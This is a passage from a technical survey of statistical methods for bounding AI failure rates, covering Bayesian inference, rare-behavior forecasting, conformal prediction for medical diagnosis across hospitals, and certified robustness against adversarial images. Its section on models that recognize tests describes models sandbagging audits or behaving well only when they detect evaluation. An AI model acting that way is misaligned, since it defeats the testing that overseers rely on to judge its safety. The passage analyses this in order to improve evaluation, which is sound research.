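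The transport assumption can also fail if the prepared starting points differ from the situations the agent creates for itself, or if the agent learns from earlier attempts. The method separately assumes that the agent can't skip a milestone or complete the task by another route. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite work by Højmark and colleagues in which milestone tests sometimes underestimated how often agents completed a whole task, an error that would make a dangerous agent look safe.

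### The worst prior that fits a few beliefs

An ordinary Bayesian estimate requires a complete prior, but few people have beliefs about every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two statements, such as "I am 90% confident that this failure never occurs." It then uses whichever prior consistent with those statements gives the highest average failure rate after updating on the data.

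Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, give a formula for this. Let θ be the probability that the failure rate is zero. The worst prior puts the remaining 1 − θ on a single rate q. If q is large, the failure would probably have shown up in testing, and if q is tiny, it adds little to the average. The worst value is near 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of clean tests, and the average failure rate is then at most

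$$\frac{1-\theta}{\theta\,(n+1)}\left(1-\frac{1}{n+1}\right)^n\approx\frac{0.37\,(1-\theta)}{\theta\, n}$$

After 1,000 clean tests, different methods give very different results:

| Method | Prior belief | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact 95% upper bound | None | 1 in 334 |
| Ordinary Bayesian average | All rates equally likely | 1 in 1,002 |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | 90% chance of zero, nothing else stated | At most 1 in 24,500 |
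| Ordinary Bayesian average | 90% chance of zero, other rates equally likely | 1 in 9 million |

The last two rows start from the same 90% belief. The ordinary estimate is about 370 times lower because it spreads the remaining 10% evenly over all failure rates up to 100%, and 1,000 tests without a failure rule out nearly all of those rates. An analyst might choose the even spread for convenience, without noticing how much it lowers the estimate. Conservative inference removes this source of false confidence.

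The worst-case average still depends on θ, the stated belief. Reducing that average to one in 100,000 takes about 37,000 clean tests if θ is 50%, about 4,100 if it is 90%, and about 370 if it is 99%. Someone can therefore avoid about 99% of the testing by stating 99% instead of 50%. The guarantee covers only the calculation, and only people who accept the stated belief can rely on it.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated underwater robot that turns valves. They set the true chance of a catastrophic failure at one in 100,000 each time the robot left a dangerous state, such as muddy water. With θ = 90% and data from 49 simulated missions without such a failure, the method estimated the chance at 3.2 in 100,000, about three times the true value. By the formula, that estimate implies about 1,300 failure-free exits from the dangerous state. With that many exits, a uniform prior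 would have given an average of about one in 1,300, nearly 80 times the true value. The conservative estimate was closer because it relied on a belief that the failure rate was very low, and the simulation was set up so that this belief was roughly right.

A belief that the failure rate is exactly zero is hard to defend for a language model, which chooses its words partly at random and gives most outputs at least a tiny probability, though it may be reasonable for a simple program. A weaker belief would be a 90% chance that the rate is below one in 100,000. After 4,100 clean tests, the worst-case average is then about one in 51,000, twice as high as with the belief in a zero rate. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to several beliefs of this kind and calculates both the lowest and the highest averages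 that fit them. The gap between the two is the uncertainty that the stated beliefs do not resolve. For events that robots meet regularly, the paper uses a set of priors instead of a single one, which also gives a range of estimates.

### Forecasts from near-failures

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how likely a prompt is to produce a harmful answer. Two prompts may both get a safe answer in a test, even though the model would give a harmful answer to one of them once in 100 tries and to the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures this probability for each prompt and uses the highest values to forecast how the model will behave on many more prompts.

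They rely on a pattern from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations. Let Q(n) be the probability of a harmful answer for a prompt that is among the worst one in n. For large n, they find that approximately

$$-\log Q(n)=C\,n^{-c}$$

where C and c are constants, which they estimate from the ten highest-risk prompts in the test. For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one in a million chance of causing harm, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, shrinking by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase, the worst prompt in 10,000 has a chance of about one in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 60. A test of 1,000 prompts could therefore warn of a serious failure without producing a single harmful answer.

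To check this, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tried them on Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were, but the remaining errors were large enough to raise the average logarithmic error to 1.7, or a factor of about 50. The method understated the risk in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the results for all the prompts instead of extrapolating from the highest ones, understated it in 72%.

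These forecasts err on the safe side more than half the time, while an exact 95% bound understates the rate at most 5% of the time if its assumptions hold. However, the forecasts give a useful number where the exact bound gives only "less than 3/n." They have no error bars, and Jones and colleagues checked them only for deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is easy to compute. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its tries.

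A deployment can be dangerous even if no single prompt is. If 500,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of causing harm, at least one will do so with probability 99.3%. Measuring such small probabilities by repetition is expensive, and Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, describe a cheaper method. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. This is a form of importance sampling:

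$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i\,\frac{P(o_i)}{Q(o_i)}$$

Here oᵢ is an answer from the unsafe version, hᵢ is 1 if it is harmful and 0 otherwise, and P and Q are the probabilities that the original and unsafe versions give that answer. With 500 samples from the unsafe version, Angell and colleagues can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would include no harmful answers about 95% of the time.

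This avoids the need for huge samples, but only for one prompt at a time, and somebody still has to choose the prompts. The estimate can also be too low if the original model gives some kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely gives. A finite sample will then usually miss that kind of answer, and the result won't show that anything is missing.

A third approach is to put the model under stress. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) repeats the same prompts many times and raises the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. Models with similar scores on ordinary tests had quite different failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini thought stress testing could at best help find faults in software, because programs, unlike bridges, have no clear scale of stress from which to extrapolate.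 Temperature is a better scale than most, since the probability of each answer changes smoothly with it. But converting a failure rate at high temperature into the rate at the normal setting requires a further model. Broadwater also warns that repeated answers may be correlated.

### Models that recognize a test

All these methods depend on a model behaving the same way in tests as in use. Kaur warns that this assumption can fail, citing work on models that deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation. In September 2026, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the safety tests of its leading model. The caution states that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness, meaning signs that the model knows it is being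 tested. OpenAI also revised the card's section on metagaming, which is when a model reasons about how it is graded or rewarded.

Test prompts may be easy to recognize. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. Real attacks might look more like the test prompts than these requests do, but no large public collection of real attacks exists to check this.

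An exact bound on a model's failure rate assumes that the model behaves the same way in testing as in use, so the bound is invalid if the model recognizes tests and behaves differently in them. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests, always behaves well in those, and fails in the rest as often as it does in use. Its failure rate in testing is then a tenth of its rate in use, so 299 tests without a failure bound the rate in use at 10% instead of 1%. If the model recognizes every test and always behaves well in them, the tests put no bound on the rate in use. Testers usually don't know what share of tests a model recognizes, and a model that never mentions being tested in its reasoning may still have noticed.

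A Bayesian calculation can include this possibility. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a bad model recognizes every test and behaves well throughout. A bad model then has at least a 5% chance of a clean record, however long the record is, so the likelihood ratio can never fall below 0.05. Starting from even odds, the chance that the model is bad stays above 4.7% even after a billion clean tests. A cost ratio of 100 requires that chance to be below 1%, so no amount of testing of this kind would justify release. Kaur argues more generally that if a single strategy governs a model's behavior in all tests, the information from those tests is limited by what that strategy reveals, and adding up the evidence from each test overstates the total.

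Littlewood and Strigini describe a simple way to allow for doubtful assumptions, which is to count the system as failing whenever an assumption is false. If testers have a 5% doubt that the tests reflect real behavior, they cannot claim a failure probability below 5%. To claim one in 100,000, they would need to be at least 99.999% sure of the assumption. This is very pessimistic, because a model that recognizes tests would not necessarily cause harm every time it is used. But it shows that when harms are very rare, doubt about the assumptions can easily exceed the claimed failure rate.

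Test recognition weakens the other methods too. An agent that deliberately fails in an audit will succeed more often in deployment, which violates the transport assumption in the direction that understates risk. If a model makes harmful answers less likely whenever a prompt looks like a test, forecasts from near-failures could be too low. Jones and colleagues did not study this kind of difference between test and deployment prompts.

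Making the tests more like real use would help every method. OpenAI's September card includes a section on forecasting misaligned behavior by simulating deployment with the company's internal coding traffic. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their forecasts to a system already in use, to estimate how much longer it can run at low risk. Its prompts would then come from real use, so the system would have no test to recognize. The developer would have to release the model first, but rising probabilities of harm could warn the developer before the first failure.

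## Prediction sets in medical diagnosis when the patients change

A hospital that uses AI for diagnosis wants to know how far to trust the answer for each patient, which it can't learn from an overall failure rate. One solution is a prediction set, a list of diagnoses that should include the right one with a stated probability, such as 90%. Conformal prediction can build these sets around any model and comes with a guarantee. The main alternative is to have the model give a probability for each diagnosis and adjust those probabilities until they match real outcomes. Researchers have tested both methods on patients from new hospitals, where both can fail badly.

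### Building a prediction set

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains split conformal prediction, the most common version. This method needs a trained model and some calibration cases, which are patients with known diagnoses whose data were not used in training.

Suppose a model is given a photograph of a skin lesion and divides 100% probability among mole, melanoma and wart. A clinic wants 90% coverage and has 20 calibration patients.

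1. The clinic gives each calibration patient a score, equal to 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. If the lesion was a melanoma and the model gave melanoma 75%, the score is 0.25. High scores mean bad mistakes.
2. It sorts the scores and takes the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of calibration patients, α is the accepted error and the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 21 × 0.9 = 18.9, so the 19th smallest. Say this score is 0.70.
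3. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis that would score 0.70 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%.

A patient with a predicted probability of 90% for mole gets the prediction set {mole}. A patient with 55% for mole, 35% for melanoma and 10% for wart gets {mole, melanoma}.

The guarantee comes from a symmetry. Add the new patient's score, for the true diagnosis, to the other 20. If the 21 patients are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived was equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 21. The set contains the true diagnosis if the rank is 19 or lower, which has a probability of 19/21, or 90.5%. Using the 18th score, a plain 90% of 20, would give only 85.7%, so the method needs the correction in step 2. In general, if no scores are tied,

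$$1-\alpha\;\le\;P(\text{set contains the true diagnosis})\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

This argument makes no assumptions about the model. A poor model produces large prediction sets, but they don't omit the correct diagnosis more often than the guarantee allows. With 1,000 calibration patients, the upper limit on average coverage is 0.1 percentage points above the target, so the method is barely conservative, unlike the exact interval for a failure rate.

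Prediction sets can also be empty. If a model's top diagnosis is right 97% of the time, giving every patient at least one diagnosis would exceed a 90% coverage target, so the method returns empty sets for the patients whose top diagnoses have the lowest confidence scores.

### An average over all patients

The guarantee holds for any model and any population, but only on average over patients. Angelopoulos and Bates describe two groups that make up 90% and 10% of the population. If the prediction sets always contain the correct label for the larger group and never for the smaller one, overall coverage is 90%, which still satisfies a 90% guarantee.

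The 90% coverage guarantee is an average over the calibration samples the clinic might have drawn. If the clinic calibrates on 60 patients, there is a 44% chance that the true coverage is below 90% and a 10% chance that it is below 85%. With 1,000 patients, the true coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) note in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* that it is generally impossible to guarantee 90% coverage for each individual patient without strong assumptions, unless the prediction sets are trivially large. If a hospital has seen only one patient with an exact combination of characteristics, it can't observe how often the sets are right for such patients.

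Groups are more manageable, but ordinary conformal prediction can provide too little coverage for the ones that matter most. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025), a model sorted skin images into seven conditions, with 500 images for calibration. Overall coverage was on target, but it was above target for moles, the most common condition, and below target for every other condition, including melanoma.

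*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) predicted deaths in intensive care from 106,488 first-day records at 82 hospitals, using separate hospitals for training, calibration and testing. With boosted decision trees, a common type of model, overall coverage was 89.5%, almost exactly on target. But coverage was 97.1% among survivors and 15.5% among patients who died, so the sets for about five out of six patients who died did not include death.

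The guarantee allows this because deaths were rare. In seven of the study's ten rounds, fewer than 10% of the test patients died, so sets that missed every death could still have had 90% coverage. The result also depended heavily on the model. A logistic regression that gave deaths extra weight in training covered 88.8% of them.

The usual solution is to calibrate each group separately, but this makes the sets larger. When You and colleagues used a separate threshold for each outcome, coverage of deaths rose to 90.3%, and about a quarter of patients got the uninformative set {survives, dies}. The sets still missed every death among the third of patients with the lowest predicted risk. Using separate thresholds for each outcome within each third of predicted risk fixed this, but 63.7% of patients then got the uninformative set.

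Each threshold also needs its own cases: at least nine for a 90% threshold, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With fewer cases, the score specified by the formula in step 2 doesn't exist, and the only safe set is the one that contains every diagnosis. This is a serious obstacle for rare diseases.

### Calibrated probabilities

Neural networks often report overconfident probabilities. Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. A network computes a raw score for each diagnosis, called a logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same number T before the conversion. Logits of 2 and 0 normally become 88% and 12%, but with T = 2 they become 73% and 27%. Developers choose the T that makes the probabilities best fit a set of calibration cases. The scaling doesn't change the ranking of a patient's diagnoses.

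A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting points. If the networks disagree about a patient, the average is less confident. A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior over its internal settings and averages over the settings that remain plausible after training. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) point out in *JUCAL* that the resulting probabilities would be calibrated if the prior were correct, but in practice the correct prior is usually unknown. They add that ensembles aren't inherently calibrated either, and that a single temperature can leave a model overconfident about unfamiliar cases and underconfident about familiar ones, with the two errors canceling on average.

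Researchers usually measure calibration by the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the predictions into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average prediction in each bin with what happened:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{observed rate}_b-\text{average prediction}_b\bigr|$$

Here n_b is the number of patients in bin b and N is the total. If a model gives each of 100 patients an 80% risk and 60 of them turn out to be ill, that bin has an error of 20 percentage points. Like coverage, the ECE is an average, so it can hide errors within subgroups. If the predictions in a bin are ten points too high for men and ten points too low for women, the errors can cancel.

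None of these methods has a guarantee like the conformal one. Temperature scaling finds the best value of T for the calibration cases, but even the best value may fit poorly, and no theorem limits the error on new patients without further assumptions about the model. Conformal prediction avoids this problem because it guarantees only how often the set will contain the right diagnosis, not how likely each diagnosis is. Someone could also build a 90% set by adding diagnoses until their probabilities sum to 90%, but as Angelopoulos and Bates explain, its coverage would be 90% only if the probabilities were right.

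The two approaches can work together, since conformal prediction can use calibrated probabilities for its scores, but sometimes this has no benefit. You et al. prove that when there are only two possible outcomes, temperature scaling doesn't change any conformal set. Probabilities are still more useful than sets for decisions that weigh harms against benefits. A patient with a 65% risk and one with a 95% risk may get the same set, but a doctor might recommend a dangerous treatment only to the second.

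### From Vellore to Boston

In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) tested both approaches on the same patients. The data came from 400 people at a hospital in Vellore, India, 250 of whom had chronic kidney disease. Eniolade trained five types of model on 279 of the 400, used 60 for calibration and tested on the other 61. All five models ranked every ill test patient above every healthy one. Eniolade then applied the models to 97 patients from a Boston hospital, 23 of whom had the disease.

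The coverage target was 90%. The last column shows the ECE of the best version of each model's probabilities. For four of the five models, that version was recalibrated with a flexible curve instead of a single temperature.

| Model | Coverage, Vellore | Coverage, Boston | Boston patients with one wrong diagnosis | Boston patients with an empty set | ECE, Vellore to Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
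| Logistic regression | 80.3% | 23.7% | 74 | 0 | 0.022 to 0.761 |
| Random forest | 96.7% | 20.6% | 58 | 19 | 0.000 to 0.753 |
| Boosted trees | 96.7% | 22.7% | 24 | 51 | 0.007 to 0.680 |
| Support vector machine | 91.8% | 21.6% | 70 | 6 | 0.015 to 0.755 |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 24.7% | 72 | 1 | 0.016 to 0.753 |

The calibrated probabilities therefore did no better than the guaranteed sets. An ECE of 0.75 means that the predicted risks were wrong by 75 percentage points on average. The models' rankings of the Boston patients were also close to random.

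Logistic regression seems to have predicted the disease for all 97 Boston patients. Each of its prediction sets contained exactly one diagnosis, and its coverage of 23.7% equals the share of patients who had the disease. Its ECE of 0.761 is almost what a model would get by giving every patient a risk of 100%.

Eniolade gives three explanations. Kidney disease was much less common in Boston (24% of patients, against 62.5% in Vellore). Seven of the 24 inputs were missing from the Boston records, so Eniolade filled in typical values from Vellore. And the Vellore patients were too easy to tell apart. The difference in prevalence can't be the main cause, because it would not have ruined the rankings and the 39-point gap is too small to explain errors of 68 to 76 points, so the inputs must have meant something different in the two places.

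One model's coverage was only 80.3% even in Vellore. With so few patients, coverage that low would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so one such result among five models isn't surprising. Eniolade attributes it to the model's poorly calibrated probabilities, but the conformal guarantee doesn't depend on good calibration.

The five coverage figures for Boston are almost the same, but the danger differs greatly. Boosted trees gave a single wrong diagnosis to 24 patients, and logistic regression to 74. Coverage doesn't show this difference because it counts an empty set as a miss, although a doctor would see it as a refusal to answer.

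Eniolade calls the Boston comparison a stress test because the records come from a small public sample meant for developing software. The comparison shows how completely the guarantee can fail when exchangeability is false, but not how often such failures occur.

### Other hospitals, other devices and a pandemic

Coverage doesn't always fall sharply when a model moves to new hospitals. In the intensive-care study, overall coverage stayed within one percentage point of the target even though the test hospitals had contributed no data to training or calibration. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage*, the model's coverage fell from 90.4% to 84.2% on images from different devices.

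In blood tests for sepsis, coverage on patients from a new study depended on the model's inputs. Shukla, Tib and Garg (2026), in *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift*, used data from four studies with a total of 936 patients, 248 of whom died. They repeatedly trained and calibrated a model on three of the studies and tested it on the fourth. A model using the activity of 7,660 genes had 56% coverage against a target of 90%, and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.59. A model using 50 summary scores for groups of related genes had 91% coverage and an ECE of 0.21.

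But the second model wasn't much better at predicting death. Both models ranked patients only slightly better than chance, and a model that weak can reach 91% coverage only by often returning both outcomes. In this study, as in the kidney study, the guaranteed sets and the probabilities failed together.

Mehrtens and colleagues separately tested two kinds of change on a model trained to detect tumors in tissue images from three clinics. Its coverage fell below the target at two other clinics, where the images looked different. Coverage also fell when they kept the original clinics' images and changed only the proportions of healthy and tumor tissue. The second change is easy to overlook because each image looks like those in the calibration set.

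The same event can also affect similar models very differently. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) used the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural experiment, with supply-chain records instead of medical data. The eight prediction tasks had training data from before February 2020, calibration data from the next few months and test data from after July 2020. Coverage fell from 84–94% to 12–22% in three tasks but stayed at 99.9% in another. Models that relied heavily on one input tended to fail worst, especially if that input was one that hardly ever recurs, such as a transaction number.

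### Repairs and their price

Reweighting requires no diagnoses from the new hospital. If women make up 20% of the calibration patients but 50% of the new hospital's patients, each woman's score counts 2.5 times and each man's 0.625 times in the threshold calculation. With many inputs, the weights come from an estimate of how much more or less common each kind of patient is at the new hospital. This restores the guarantee if the weights are correct and patients with the same inputs have the same chance of disease in both places. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, note that reweighting generally fails if the disease looks different at the new hospital, for example because of a new scanner.

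If the disease looks the same in the new patients and only its frequency differs, a hospital can weight by diagnosis instead. For the kidney data, each ill patient would count 0.38 times and each healthy one twice. But the models' outputs for ill patients differed between Boston and Vellore, so these weights would not have helped. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic cancer, coverage was 84.7% both with and without reweighting, against a target of 95%.

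Recalibration on local patients is more dependable. The hospital collects new cases with known diagnoses and repeats the three steps, which restores the guarantee if future patients resemble those cases. Mehrtens and colleagues restored coverage to the target with 1,000 images from the new clinics. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, recalibrating on 1,000 images from an outside source gave 90.2% coverage for a 90% target. Shukla and colleagues also restored coverage with labeled patients from the hospital they had held out.

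However, prediction sets that contain the correct label as often as promised are often much larger. Siahkali and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise and distortion to photographs of ten kinds of object, aiming for sets that contained the correct label 80% of the time. They compared the original calibration, recalibration with correct labels for the changed images, and their own method, which needs no new labels. Their method uses the model's guesses as labels where the model is confident and random labels elsewhere.

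| Strength of the change | No repair | No new labels | Correct new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 75.9%, 0.9 objects per set | 90.1%, 1.5 objects | 80.2%, 1.0 objects |
| Medium | 51.5%, 0.9 objects per set | 90.9%, 3.8 objects | 79.8%, 2.3 objects |
| Strong | 30.0%, 0.8 objects per set | 78.4%, 4.8 objects | 80.0%, 5.1 objects |

If the method isn't adjusted when the patients change, the prediction sets stay small but coverage, the share of sets that contain the true diagnosis, falls sharply. Adjusting it with correct labels from the new patients keeps coverage at 80%, but the sets grow fivefold. The method that uses no new labels does surprisingly well here, but it overshoots the coverage target when the change is mild or medium, and its coverage dropped to 52.5% on distorted handwritten digits.

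Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, adjusts the sets continually. After each patient whose true diagnosis becomes known, it changes the error level:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{miss}_t)$$

Here miss is 1 if the last set missed the true diagnosis and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With a 10% target and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. These changes balance when one set in ten misses. This requires no assumption about the patients, because the level can't drift far below 0 or above 1. Below 0, the sets contain every diagnosis and can't miss, and above 1, they are empty and always miss.

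This guarantee applies only to average coverage over the long run, not to any particular week, and the method needs diagnoses to arrive promptly. The guarantee tightens with more patients, but after 1,000 patients with these settings, it ensures only that average coverage is within about nine percentage points of 90%. In Lee's three worst tasks, the method raised coverage by 48 to 72 points. But in one of them, with 459 possible labels, the sets grew to contain between 74% and 89% of the labels. Lee considered only one of the three tasks usable afterward, and its sets still contained about 30% of 45 labels.

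Larger prediction sets are especially unhelpful when a question has just two answers, as medical questions often do, because a set containing both rules nothing out. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that 90% coverage could mean 80% correct single answers, 10% sets with both answers and 10% wrong answers, or 90% sets with both answers and 10% wrong answers. When they grouped the seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, most sets contained both kinds at high levels of coverage. For a model like the logistic regression in Boston, which apparently gave everyone a risk near 100%, recalibration would put both answers in nearly every set.

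Mehrtens and colleagues also ask whether new labeled images might be better used to improve the model. Zhou and colleagues propose a compromise that divides the new cases into two parts. They use one part to train a small second model that predicts where the old model will be wrong, and the other to calibrate the sets. The guarantee of average coverage holds, and the sets grow mainly for patients on whom the old model is unreliable.

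### A fall in coverage as an alarm

Eniolade argues that the collapse in Boston was itself useful, because an operator who sees coverage fall from 97% to 22% learns at once that the model is working outside its valid domain. This is true, and ten patients are enough to detect a collapse that large. Five or fewer correct sets among ten patients would occur only 0.2% of the time if coverage were 90%, but 99% of the time if it were 22%.

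But the operator has to know the true diagnoses of those ten patients, and detecting a smaller decline takes many more patients. A clinic would need about 190 labeled cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 90% to 84% in the skin-lesion study, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Some diagnoses take weeks to confirm, and others are never confirmed. Doctors tend to do further tests on patients who already seem ill, so the patients with confirmed diagnoses aren't a fair sample.

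The operator could also raise the alarm without conformal prediction, since the same ten diagnoses would be enough to see that a model predicting near-certain illness was wrong about most patients. An alarm based on average coverage would not have gone off in the intensive-care study, where the average was 89.5% but the sets missed most of the deaths. A hospital that cares about a particular group has to track coverage for that group.

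Some signs of a shift are visible without knowing the true diagnoses. In the skin-lesion study, the average set grew from 1.56 to 1.89 diagnoses on the new devices. Boosted trees gave more than half the patients in Boston an empty set, compared with about 3% in Vellore. In *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*, a model misclassified 129 of 789 lymphoma samples from a different source, but its conformal version flagged 112 of those as uncertain, so prediction sets can still be useful when their guarantee fails.

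These signs are unreliable, though. Logistic regression gave every Boston patient exactly one diagnosis, which looks like confidence, and in Lee's worst tasks the sets shrank as coverage fell sharply. Standard statistical tests for a change in the inputs were no more useful, since they raised an alarm in all eight of Lee's tasks, including the one where coverage stayed at 99.9%. A hospital adopting a model could instead run it on its first 30 patients with confirmed diagnoses, without showing doctors the results, and count how often the sets include the confirmed diagnosis. This check would almost certainly detect a fall in coverage to 56%, as in the sepsis study, but would usually miss a fall to 84%.

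## Proved and tested robustness of image classifiers

Unlike a move to a new hospital, an attack changes a model's inputs in ways chosen to exploit its weak points. For most photographs that an ordinary neural network classifies correctly, a computer can find a change that is too small for people to notice but makes the network give a different answer. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect, so a long record of correct answers on ordinary photographs is little evidence that a model can resist attack.

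There are two common ways to measure the size of a change to a digital photograph, which is a list of color values from 0 to 255. The first is the largest change to any single value, often limited to 8 steps. The second is the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with the full range of 255 steps counted as 1. A change of length 1.0 could alter one value by the full range or about a thousand values by 8 steps each. Most of the evidence comes from two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10, with tiny pictures of ten kinds of object, and ImageNet, with larger pictures of 1,000 kinds.

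### Two defenses

Adversarial training attacks the network while it learns. For each training photograph x with correct label y, the developer looks for the change δ, no larger than a limit ε, that does the most harm, and adjusts the network's settings θ to reduce that harm:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\text{loss}(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Bigr]$$

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses the worst change that a particular attack finds. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that this understates the true worst case. The developer judges the finished network by attacking it again and counting the test photographs it still classifies correctly.

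Randomized smoothing runs an existing network on many noisy copies of a photograph and returns the most frequent answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that this answer can't change if the photograph changes by less than a certain distance, called the radius, which they compute for each photograph. Certified accuracy is the share of test photographs that a model classifies correctly with a radius of at least a given size.

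Tested accuracy can be too high because an attack can miss an adversarial example, and certified accuracy can be too low because a proof can fail to cover a safe photograph. A model's true accuracy under the worst changes therefore lies between the two, as *LiST* (2026) explains.

### From votes to a radius

Suppose the photograph shows a dog. The certificate takes three steps, after a small separate sample has identified "dog" as the likely winner.

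1. Make n copies of the photograph and add independent random noise to every color value. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the noise level.
2. Count how many copies the network labels "dog." From this count, compute a lower bound on p, the share of votes "dog" would get from infinitely many copies, using a one-sided exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval at 99.9% confidence.
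3. If the bound is above one half, convert it to a radius:

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$$

Here p̲ is the lower bound, and Φ⁻¹ is the normal quantile function, which gives the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a given share of a normal distribution lies.

The formula comes from a worst case. Many different networks could give "dog" the same share of votes around this photograph. Cohen and colleagues show that the one most easily fooled by a change of length d divides the possible images with a flat boundary at right angles to the change. For that network, the share of votes for "dog" falls to

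$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other network with the same share does at least as well, so the proof does not depend on how the network works.

If all n copies get the label "dog," the lower bound is 0.001 to the power 1/n. The calculation is the same as for n safety tests with no failures, where a vote for another label counts as a failure.

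| Noisy copies, all labeled "dog" | Lower bound on the share | Radius, in noise levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 4.35 |

With few copies, the caution of the exact bound considerably reduces the radius. If the true share of votes for "dog" is 99%, the largest radius the formula can justify is 2.33 noise levels. With 99 votes out of 100, the lower bound is 91.1% and the radius is only 1.35. With 99,000 out of 100,000, the radius is 2.29, so the extra computation recovers nearly all of the lost radius. When the votes are unanimous, each tenfold increase in copies adds less to the radius than the one before.

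Running more copies would raise the radius much more than using a less cautious formula. After 100 unanimous votes, the Jeffreys bound would raise the radius from 1.50 to 1.62 noise levels. But a label with a true share just below that bound would win all 100 votes 0.45% of the time, more than four times the permitted error. Keeping the original formula and running 1,000 copies would raise the radius to 2.46 if the votes were still unanimous, and the guarantee would hold.

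The exact interval is more trustworthy here than in most AI tests. The computer generates the noise itself, so the votes are independent and each has the same chance of being "dog."

The remaining drawback is that certification is slow. With 100,000 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 photograph and 110 seconds for one from ImageNet, on a graphics card of the time. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, a 2026 paper, reports certification almost ten times as fast, partly by approximating the network near each photograph with a linear function. Such an approximation preserves the guarantee only if the bound accounts for its error.

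### Defenses that passed their tests

The best argument for proving robustness is that earlier defenses without proofs were broken. Cohen and colleagues cite several papers that did this, including Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Most attacks follow the gradient, which shows how each small change to the photograph would affect the network's answer. Some defenses made the gradient useless to the attacker but left the adversarial examples in place. They passed tests with standard attacks but failed once someone searched for those examples in another way.

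Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein later built a better test, AutoAttack, by combining four attacks into a standard suite, and used it to retest more than 50 defended models. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), many of the original papers had overstated their models' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Overstatement was always the likely error, since a weak attack can only make a defense look stronger. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now applies AutoAttack to all its entries, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models there for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 steps per value.

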